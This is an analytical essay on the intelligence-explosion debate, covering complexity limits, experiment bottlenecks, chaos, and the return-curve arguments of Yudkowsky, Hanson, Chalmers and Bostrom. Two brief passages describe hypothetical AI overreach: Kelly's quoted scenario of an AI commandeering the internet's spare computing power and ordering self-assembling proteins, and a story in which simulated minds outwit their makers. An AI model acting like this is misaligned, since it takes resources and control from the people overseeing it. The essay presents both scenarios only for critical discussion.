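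Gwern's other replies argue that diminishing improvements in ability can still bring large rewards. The best chess program of 2016 was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, so it should score about 94% against him in a single game and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes may greatly increase its profits, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans came to control the planet.

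These examples are good evidence that a small lead can matter a great deal in competition, but like Felten's chess ratings, they do not show how much sooner a better machine would make the next improvement.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither people nor machines are all-powerful. That conclusion holds because proofs of impossibility apply to any computer, however intelligent. To show that complexity also limits self-improvement, a critic would have to identify the problems an AI must solve to improve itself, then show that good approximations to them are out of reach and that more hardware cannot compensate.

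### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern's list of ways around a hard problem includes the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false. This happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If P differs from NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method, but it could still have one that is much faster than exponential. The hypothesis was that no such method exists. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a version in which solving satisfiability problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

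On October 28, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI had announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the proof has a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Both companies' algorithms can also count how many choices of values meet all the conditions, which is a harder problem.

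According to Aaronson, the running time of OpenAI's method is roughly exp(n/√log n), which is only just below exponential because √log n grows very slowly. If the formula is taken literally, with natural logarithms, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds about 27 variables when n is a million and 37 when n is a trillion. With a running time of 2ⁿ, it adds ten at any size. Naam's rule that exponentially more computing power brings linear progress is therefore slightly wrong for 3-SAT.

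OpenAI's algorithm makes no difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. For the better of its two versions, the input must have at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Szeider's calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, so a simpler method might become useful on smaller inputs.

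Many proofs that particular problems need a certain amount of time assumed the hypothesis, so after the refutation they no longer support those claims. Critics of an intelligence explosion can no longer say that NP-hard problems in general probably take exponential time. But the result does not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. That question remains open, and Aaronson took some comfort that it was not among OpenAI's October 6 results, "surely not for lack of trying". NP-hard problems may still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

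Breaking a supposed barrier can also save very little time. In the same month, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to speed up 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The conjectured minimum time was essentially n², and their method takes about n to the power 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

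### A floor under matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is more directly relevant to AI, since training and running a neural network consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Volker Strassen found a way in 1969 to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this method on larger and larger blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to just above 2.37.

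In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained it to other researchers. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can have a lower one. This disproved the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would mean that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes this conjecture.

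For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the exponents give these numbers of steps:

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | about 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| The old conjecture, now disproved | 2 | 100 million |

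By this count, AI found a threefold improvement on the previous record and then proved that the further tenfold improvement many researchers had hoped for is impossible. An intelligent machine could not now improve this exponent any further.

Constant factors determine whether a method with a lower exponent is faster in practice. Gwern notes that one of the earlier record-setting methods, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, saves time only on matrices too large for modern hardware. Programmers call such methods "galactic algorithms", and the 9/4 method would be another unless its overheads were much lower. Aaronson wrote on October 9 that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI had released that week. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices. Because it leaves out constant factors, it sets no exact minimum at n = 10,000, and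 engineers can still make multiplication faster at ordinary sizes through better code and chips. They can also design networks that need fewer or smaller multiplications, and no theorem about the exponent limits how much computation that could save.

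## The view that intelligence achieves little without experiment and action

Complexity theory is about problems that a machine could solve by calculating for long enough. Many scientific questions instead require experiments, because nobody yet has the facts needed to answer them. Critics who stress this often accept that machines may become much more intelligent than people, but they doubt that the extra intelligence would achieve much in a short time.

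### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium, he imagined that an AI smarter than any human appears in February 2045, on Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He quoted a scenario in which such a machine takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins. It orders some from laboratories online, and two days later they arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly himself predicted that "not much" would happen the day after the AI appears.

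Kelly argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every published paper, because the papers do not contain enough data. Researchers have to experiment on living things, which takes days, months or years, and greater intelligence does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to find out what happens to subatomic particles. Simulations can run faster than the real thing, but researchers still have to check them against it. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, but not to make discoveries instantly.

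In 2017, Kevin Kelly attacked the belief in superhuman AI more broadly. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* (2017) lists five assumptions that he rejected, including that intelligence can expand without limit. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton's technology policy blog, states that machines will almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually. But this does not answer the charge of thinkism, which concerns what such a machine could do once it existed.

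A better answer is that good planning can greatly reduce the number of experiments that have to happen one after another. Suppose that one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and that a test takes a month but works on any mixture of samples. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. A cleverer researcher tests a mixture of half the samples, then half of whichever half contains the contamination, and so on, and finishes in ten months. An even cleverer one numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in binary and runs ten tests at once, each on a mixture of all the samples that have a 1 in a particular digit. After one month, the ten results give the binary digits of the contaminated sample's number.

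No plan can take less than one month, and Kelly's argument applies to that month. In real science, fields differ in how much of the delay is unavoidable in this way and how much comes from poor choices of experiment. Kelly did not estimate these shares for any field.

### Chollet's essay and two replies

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more general argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". That December, Yudkowsky quoted most of it and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. On his blog, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title.

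Chollet first argued that intelligence cannot be general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He argued that a human brain is specialised for being human and might not survive a few days in the body of an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" consists overwhelmingly of problems with no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with coins that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

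(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 50% before the first flip and at about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. On the 73% coin, it predicts almost as well as the specialised rule after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it can never pick up the pattern in a sequence that repeats heads, tails, tails, which a person soon spots. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world with patterns, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have the most general one possible. Chollet is right that every learner needs some experience of a new situation. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the amount needed could be three days or thirty years.

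Chollet next argued that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago had no books and few intellectual challenges. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, so he expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve no more than a clever person does. Barak agreed that influential people do not usually owe their influence to intelligence alone. He also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Yudkowsky objected that all human brains are much alike, so we can learn little from the careers of geniuses about minds far outside the human range. As an example of a larger difference between minds, he noted that humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon, while even the smartest chimpanzees have not.

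Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. This is good evidence against treating the best human performance as a ceiling, but weaker evidence against Kelly, because the program relied on experiments. The rules of Go define the game completely, so the program could simulate it perfectly. It played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which would take about 560 years of continuous play at an hour a game. Laboratories cannot run experiments on cells or patients at that speed.

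Chollet also held that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He wrote that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than any of us to develop something greater than itself. Yudkowsky answered that a single agent sometimes outdoes a large group. In an online match, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players, though this may mainly show that voting on moves is a poor way to combine minds.

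Chollet's description of people is convincing, but it applies less to AI than he supposed. People have written down much of what they know, and language models train on an enormous amount of that writing. An AI can also run as thousands of copies that share their results, which is closer to a society than to one person. It still lacks unrecorded skills and equipment that nobody has built.

The essay's last main step concerns science, which Chollet considered perhaps the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, because discoveries provide better tools for making further discoveries. Yet he thought that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that progress in mathematics and medicine was at most linear. He argued that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He guessed in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*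 that adding up the significance of all scientific papers would also give a straight line.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified agent. Barak thought that science has been accelerating because its advances enable further advances. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Without an agreed unit of scientific progress, neither can prove the other wrong. Chollet's stronger claim, that bottlenecks prevent exponential growth in any complex real system, is mistaken. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for generations because people keep finding ways around shortages.

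If scientific progress really has been linear, this is evidence that other inputs may fail to keep up. The evidence is weaker for AI research, where each improvement also produces a better researcher.

Chollet's more recent statements are mainly about how AI learns. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, has "plateaued on true generalization". He wants tests of how efficiently a system infers rules and picks up skills in unfamiliar environments. In March 2026, he discussed his plans on the Lightcone podcast episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to an automated summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2030 and recommended research on systems that can improve without constant human engineering. He also said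 that newer kinds of training had brought large gains on the first two versions of his ARC test. His 2030 prediction is compatible with his 2017 essay, which was about what such a system could do once it existed.

### How much existing data can reveal

A more intelligent reader can get more out of the same evidence. Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" is the best-known optimistic account of how much more. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to change brightness in a sequence that encodes pictures. Humanity has years to study each picture before the next arrives, and very few pictures are enough for it to learn a great deal about the senders' world. The humans turn out to live in a simulation that runs far faster than the world outside, and they eventually outwit its makers.

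Yudkowsky thought that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Information theory supports part of this optimism. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of equally likely possibilities, so 33 well-chosen observations could identify one person among eight billion. A million-pixel black-and-white picture of ordinary quality contains up to eight million bits. People surely use only a small part of what they could learn from such data.

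But if two theories predict exactly the same picture, no amount of thought about the picture can show which is correct. For an apple falling near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are roughly one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to record. A perfect reasoner could think of Einstein's theory, as Yudkowsky said, but would need other measurements to confirm it.

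Progress in physics has sometimes been delayed by the lack of a theory and sometimes by the lack of evidence. In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Nobody explained this correctly until Einstein did in 1915, 56 years later. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and collider experiments confirmed that it exists in 2012, 48 years later. More intelligence could have shortened the first delay a great deal, but it could have shortened the second only by getting a suitable collider built sooner.

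AlphaFold 2's success in predicting protein shapes depended on both analysis and experiment. The system found patterns that people had missed, although it found them in about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. A more intelligent system may advance very quickly in a field where such data already exist, but in other fields someone has to collect the data first.

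### Error growth in chaotic systems

Some things remain unpredictable even to a forecaster who knows the laws exactly. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measurement eventually ruins the forecast. A simple example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by this rule:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The rule has no randomness in it. The table follows two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth.

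| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

A forecaster who measured the start as 0.3 when it was 0.300001 is completely wrong by step 20. The error roughly doubles per step on average, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely keeps the forecast useful for only about ten more steps, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Greater intelligence does not help if the forecaster already knows the rule and must use the same measurement.

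Weather is similar, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks. Averages are much easier to predict. In the example above, x spends half its time below 0.5 in the long run, from almost any starting point. An agent can also manage without long forecasts if it keeps correcting its course, as a pilot does in turbulence. Chaos would therefore disrupt a superintelligent machine's detailed long-range plans more than its general competence. It is also a minor obstacle to self-improvement, since researchers seldom need to forecast a chaotic system far ahead to design a better AI.

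### Amodei's limiting factors and the pace of adoption

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to work out how much these limits matter in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He asked how large the "marginal returns to intelligence" are when other inputs stay the same. He named five factors that can hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take a fixed time to grow and react, as do many machines.
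- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have no shortage of ideas, but they have little data from beyond the reach of present accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can.
- Laws and customs restrict what anyone may do. Clinical trials are an example, and some useful technologies spread slowly because of regulation or public fear.
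- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thought these limits would constrain intelligence at first, but that it would eventually get around many of them, though never around physical law. For example, researchers might design laboratory experiments that replace some tests on living animals. He guessed AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. This roughly tenfold speed-up would be enormous by historical standards, but 5 to 10 years is still far longer than the few days in the scenario Kelly mocked.

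Clinical trials are a good test of that guess. Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit. He is partly right, since a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to show it. But a stronger drug doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, expects regulation and slow trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, however many billions go into faster research before the trial stage. She compares medicine to housing, which has become more expensive even though builders have had for decades the technology to do better.

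In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They emphasised how long adoption takes, and compared AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and took about forty years to redesign their buildings and working practices around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

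This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker against self-improvement, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in the models themselves from their effects on the wider world, which depend on adoption and other bottlenecks. AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly.

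### Where AI research falls

Mathematics comes closest to needing only thought. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it, which is one reason AI advanced so far in mathematics in 2026. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, only three years after the company was praising their grade-school mathematics. He cautions that learning gets harder the more one already knows. Kelly's objection is another reason not to extend the trend to medicine, where a correct idea still has to wait for trials in patients.

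AI research falls between the two, but closer to mathematics. Its experiments run on computers, and a small one may take only hours. But researchers cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to train a model, which uses scarce computing power.

In the reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky supposed that AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. If the researchers ran the same experiments as before, this would imply that the work that does not speed up originally took only about 2% of the total time. If it took 20%, progress would be about five times as fast, and if it took 80%, only 1.25 times as fast. Choosing better experiments would make progress faster in each case. Yudkowsky's guess was not based on measurement, but even a fivefold speed-up would contradict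 Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

A shortage of data could be a second constraint. An AI can produce its own practice material more easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program works, than in nursing or running a company. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a lack of data might delay self-improvement even after AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion, but that progress would still accelerate.

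The two articles differ mainly on how long the delay would be. On both accounts, AI could become superhuman at programming and AI research well before it masters work that depends on experience of the physical world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise rejects the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after companies automate AI research.

The human work left over when AI does most tasks may also limit progress. In September 2026, Narayanan predicted that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. He cited software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but teams release new versions only moderately faster. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that adding more AI agents and computing power to a problem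 will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. If Narayanan is right, people will remain a bottleneck in AI research even after AI can do every task they know how to describe. That would change if AI learned to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, and no law of nature prevents it from doing so.

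## The view that reinvested intelligence brings large enough returns

Proponents of an intelligence explosion accept that improving an AI takes effort, but they argue that each gain in intelligence makes enough further gains possible to keep the process going. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report for MIRI.

### A chain reaction of improvements

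Yudkowsky explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

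For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose a first gain of one unit leads to k more units, which lead to k² more, and so on. If k is 0.5, the total approaches 2 units, and if k is 0.9, it approaches 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit. Delays matter too, since an AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest its gains much sooner than one that has to wait for a chip factory.

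Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. This would happen if returns grew only as the logarithm of the work. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding those to the work raises the yield to 6.915, and after that it barely changes.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has roughly been for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, but no single system races ahead.
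- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short.

Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of forecasts, quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

### Curves that evidence could refute

Yudkowsky thought that people relied too much on historical comparisons, because history contains examples of almost every kind of growth. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with that of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each had brought faster growth, and in 2008 he predicted that the next change would make the economy double every week to every month. Kurzweil extrapolated from Moore's law. An online commenter compared the singularity with religious beliefs in a coming new world and said that none of those had come true.

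Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate state a return curve, a formula for how much cognitive ability a given investment of computing power or research effort produces, and say which past observations its curve rules out. If history contradicted a curve, its supporters would have to drop it, and the surviving curves would give a range of predictions. For example, anyone who believes that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware would have to explain why human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees.

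Hanson distrusted this approach because nobody can directly measure quantities such as the "difficulty" of the next chip. He thought people should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a statistical pattern may break down when the conditions behind it change. Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved, so it may not hold once machines do the engineering.

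Both warnings are sound. A trend set by human researchers is a poor guide to the progress of machine researchers, but a theorist who is free to assume any unobserved curve can reach almost any conclusion.

### The evolution of the human brain

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so its ability to improve brains stayed about the same. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By his rough dates, however, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took only 1.8 million. He argues that if natural selection could keep up this pace without foresight, a mind that gets better at improving itself should improve faster and faster.

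Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made brains more efficient, evolution could have favored lower energy use, but our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better brain "algorithms" made extra brain tissue more valuable, although he admits that this doesn't show how large the effect was.

One objection is that competition among early humans may have come to depend more on intelligence, so that selection for better brains grew stronger over time. Yudkowsky agrees this probably happened but thinks genetics limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. In a population of 100,000, it needs about 768 generations to do so. If the advantage were only 0.3%, the chance would fall to 0.6% and the time would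 rise to about 7,700 generations. Evolution would therefore have become very slow if improvements had become that much less useful.

But this calculation is about offspring, and a small mental advantage might have led to many more offspring if people preferred the cleverest partners. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his inference.

Critics can also attribute much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to language. Once people could talk and write, each generation could start from what earlier ones had learned, and a species makes that leap only once. Perhaps people reached the Moon mainly because so many pooled their knowledge, in which case a better brain might add little. Yudkowsky replies that people may have only just made the leap to language. For example, they cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as AIs could.

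The fossil record cannot settle this, because it ends at the human level and provides no direct evidence about returns above it. It also doesn't show how fast a machine's intelligence would grow. If each unit of effort adds the same amount of intelligence, and a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, the machine's intelligence grows exponentially, but the doubling time could be a week or a decade.

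### Moore's law and computer chess

The engineers behind Moore's law thought no faster in 2010 than in 1970. Suppose they had been programs running on their own chips. The first doubling of computing speed would take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5. If this pattern continued, computing speed would become infinite after 36 months.

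Yudkowsky does not believe these figures, and the calculation ignores the time it takes to build factories. He uses the calculation to argue that faster engineers would at least improve chips faster than the old trend. The argument would fail only if chips became much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research, and he knows of no reason to expect that coincidence.

Critics reply that the industry had to keep adding engineers to sustain the trend. Yudkowsky knew that chip companies' research spending had grown exponentially, but pointed out that computing power had grown faster. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of the research effort. Improvements got harder to find, as the critics say, but the returns were still large.

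Yudkowsky may be too confident that the difficulty would not suddenly rise, since long, regular trends can end abruptly. He himself notes that the speed at which processors carry out sequential steps stopped improving much in 2004, after decades of rapid growth.

Yudkowsky concludes from computer chess that better algorithms usually matter more than better hardware, which favours fast self-improvement because new software needs no new factory. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary computer that performed 2.4 billion operations a second, so it should score about 95% against Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. Chess enthusiasts made these improvements in software with far fewer resources than the chip industry had.

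A critic like Felten would emphasise that chess ratings rose only linearly while the inputs grew exponentially. Yudkowsky accepts this pattern for a fixed program on faster hardware, but the Rybka figures show how much a better program can add. Still, people wrote these programs and could test them on ever faster machines. The gains are evidence that chess software had much room for improvement, but they don't show whether a program could have found them itself.

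### More minds or faster minds

Yudkowsky thinks that counting humanity's billions of brains greatly overestimates the computing power an AI would need to compete with it, because people work badly in large groups. In the online chess match that Kasparov won against "the World", about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Together they had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov, but they could share their thoughts only in words. A group of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, and he added a footnote saying that this substantially weakens the evidence.

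He sees the same problem in science, where progress has not sped up even though there are vastly more scientists. As in his reply to Chollet, he mainly blames bureaucracy, but he also considers that problems may have gotten harder about as fast as universities and companies added scientists. In that case, thousands of AI copies would run into the same difficulty.

A reader of *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the paper, found this second explanation more likely. The reader pointed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where thousands of people may work for 20 years on a result that no small team could achieve. Because both explanations predict the slowdown, it is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

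He has a better argument for the value of speed. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must be done in order, and each takes one researcher a week. If the work within a step can't be divided, ten researchers still need 100 weeks, but one researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs only ten. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas processors perform billions of operations a second. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

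Kelly argued that such a mind would still have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky accepts this for particle physics but argues that equipment is not the main constraint in most fields, because their laboratories close at night. This is some evidence for his view, although many experiments keep running after the staff go home.

Another objection is that the first advanced AI might already need a large share of the world's computers and still think slowly. Yudkowsky could not rule this out. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to play a major part in an intelligence explosion. He thought adding more minds would bring the smallest returns, making minds larger or faster would bring more, and improving their design would bring the most.

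### Hanson's many small tools

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky centred on the importance of better design. Hanson held that intelligence consists of many small tools, so no single insight would cause a sudden gain in one place. If a system's ability comes in equal parts from 1,000 tools, an insight that makes one of them ten times as good raises the total by only 0.9%.

Hanson has kept to this view. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that even insect intelligence is largely an ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead of everyone else.

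Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends partly on whether improvements spread. Poor countries can catch up with rich ones because knowledge crosses borders, whereas chimpanzees fell further behind early humans because humans' genetic improvements never reached them. An AI project could pull ahead in the same way if it kept its discoveries secret, or if its design were too unusual for others to copy. If returns were high enough, even a few days' lead might be decisive. But he admitted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code, which moved him somewhat towards Hanson's position.

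The objection applies only to an explosion inside a single project. Many companies that improve thousands of small tools and learn from one another could still produce very fast growth. Hanson himself forecast very fast growth, with the economy doubling every week to month.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for an explosion as a formal argument. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for one far beyond the human level. The step from one to the other depends on the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. With an increase of 10% as an example, the argument runs as follows:

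1. People will build an AI+. Suppose that it is 10% more intelligent than they are and is the best they can design.
2. By the proportionality thesis, a designer that is 10% more intelligent can design a system that is 10% more intelligent.
3. The AI+ can therefore design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself.
4. The same is true of that machine and of each of its successors.
5. Each machine will do what it can, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops it.
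6. Without defeaters, there will therefore be AI++.

If intelligence grows by 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations, or almost 150 years at two years per generation. Chalmers also considers machines that double in speed with every generation, so that the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, although he accepts that the laws of physics would prevent this. He allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++.

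The fourth step requires the thesis to hold at every level of intelligence. If each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level, however many generations follow. Chalmers regarded the thesis as the most promising point for critics to attack. In 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper concentrated on the thesis.

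Chalmers supports this view by saying that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs and hence to a larger increase in the next generation. Thorstad replies that this assumes the growth it is meant to establish. Chalmers's only evidence is that Turing, whose design ability was not so far above the average person's, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable.

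Thorstad objects that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns stay high for many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different. These are good objections that leave the thesis unsupported, but they do not show that it is false.

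### Bostrom's equation

In Bostrom's 2014 equation, which Benthall later adapted, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to improvement). An intelligence explosion requires optimisation power to rise a great deal while recalcitrance stays low or falls.

In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. A simple model reproduces this result. People supply a constant effort of 1, and the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence, I, which also starts at 1. Recalcitrance is 1/I, so it halves whenever intelligence doubles. This gives

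dI/dt = r × (1 + I) × I

where r is the rate at which people's effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. The table compares this case with two others that have the same starting speed.

| Month | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance stays at 1 | Recalcitrance rises with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 25 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
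| 18 | infinite | 3 | 2.1 |

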